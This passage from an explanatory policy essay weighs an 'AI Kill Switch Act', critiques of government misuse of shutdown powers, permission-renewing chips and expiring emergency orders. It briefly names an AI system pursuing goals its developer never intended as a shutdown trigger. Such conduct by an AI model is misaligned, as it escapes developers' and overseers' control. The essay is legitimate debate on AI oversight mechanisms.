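Governments can also misuse a stop. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are unlikely to use the proposed power quickly enough in a real emergency and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety. The withdrawal of Fable 5, for which the government published no specific finding, gives some support to his concern about misuse. The bill is more careful than that order was, because it requires a defined incident and allows an appeal to a court. But one of its triggers is an AI system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which a hostile official could stretch to cover a chatbot that criticises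 the government.

Some researchers propose processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. With this design, shutting down a pipeline wouldn't depend on someone noticing a danger in time. But a missed renewal could shut down a hospital's software, and whoever grants the renewals would have power over everyone who uses the chips.

Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such limit. An expiry date reduces the harm from a mistaken or malicious order, but a dangerous system could come back on because somebody missed a deadline.
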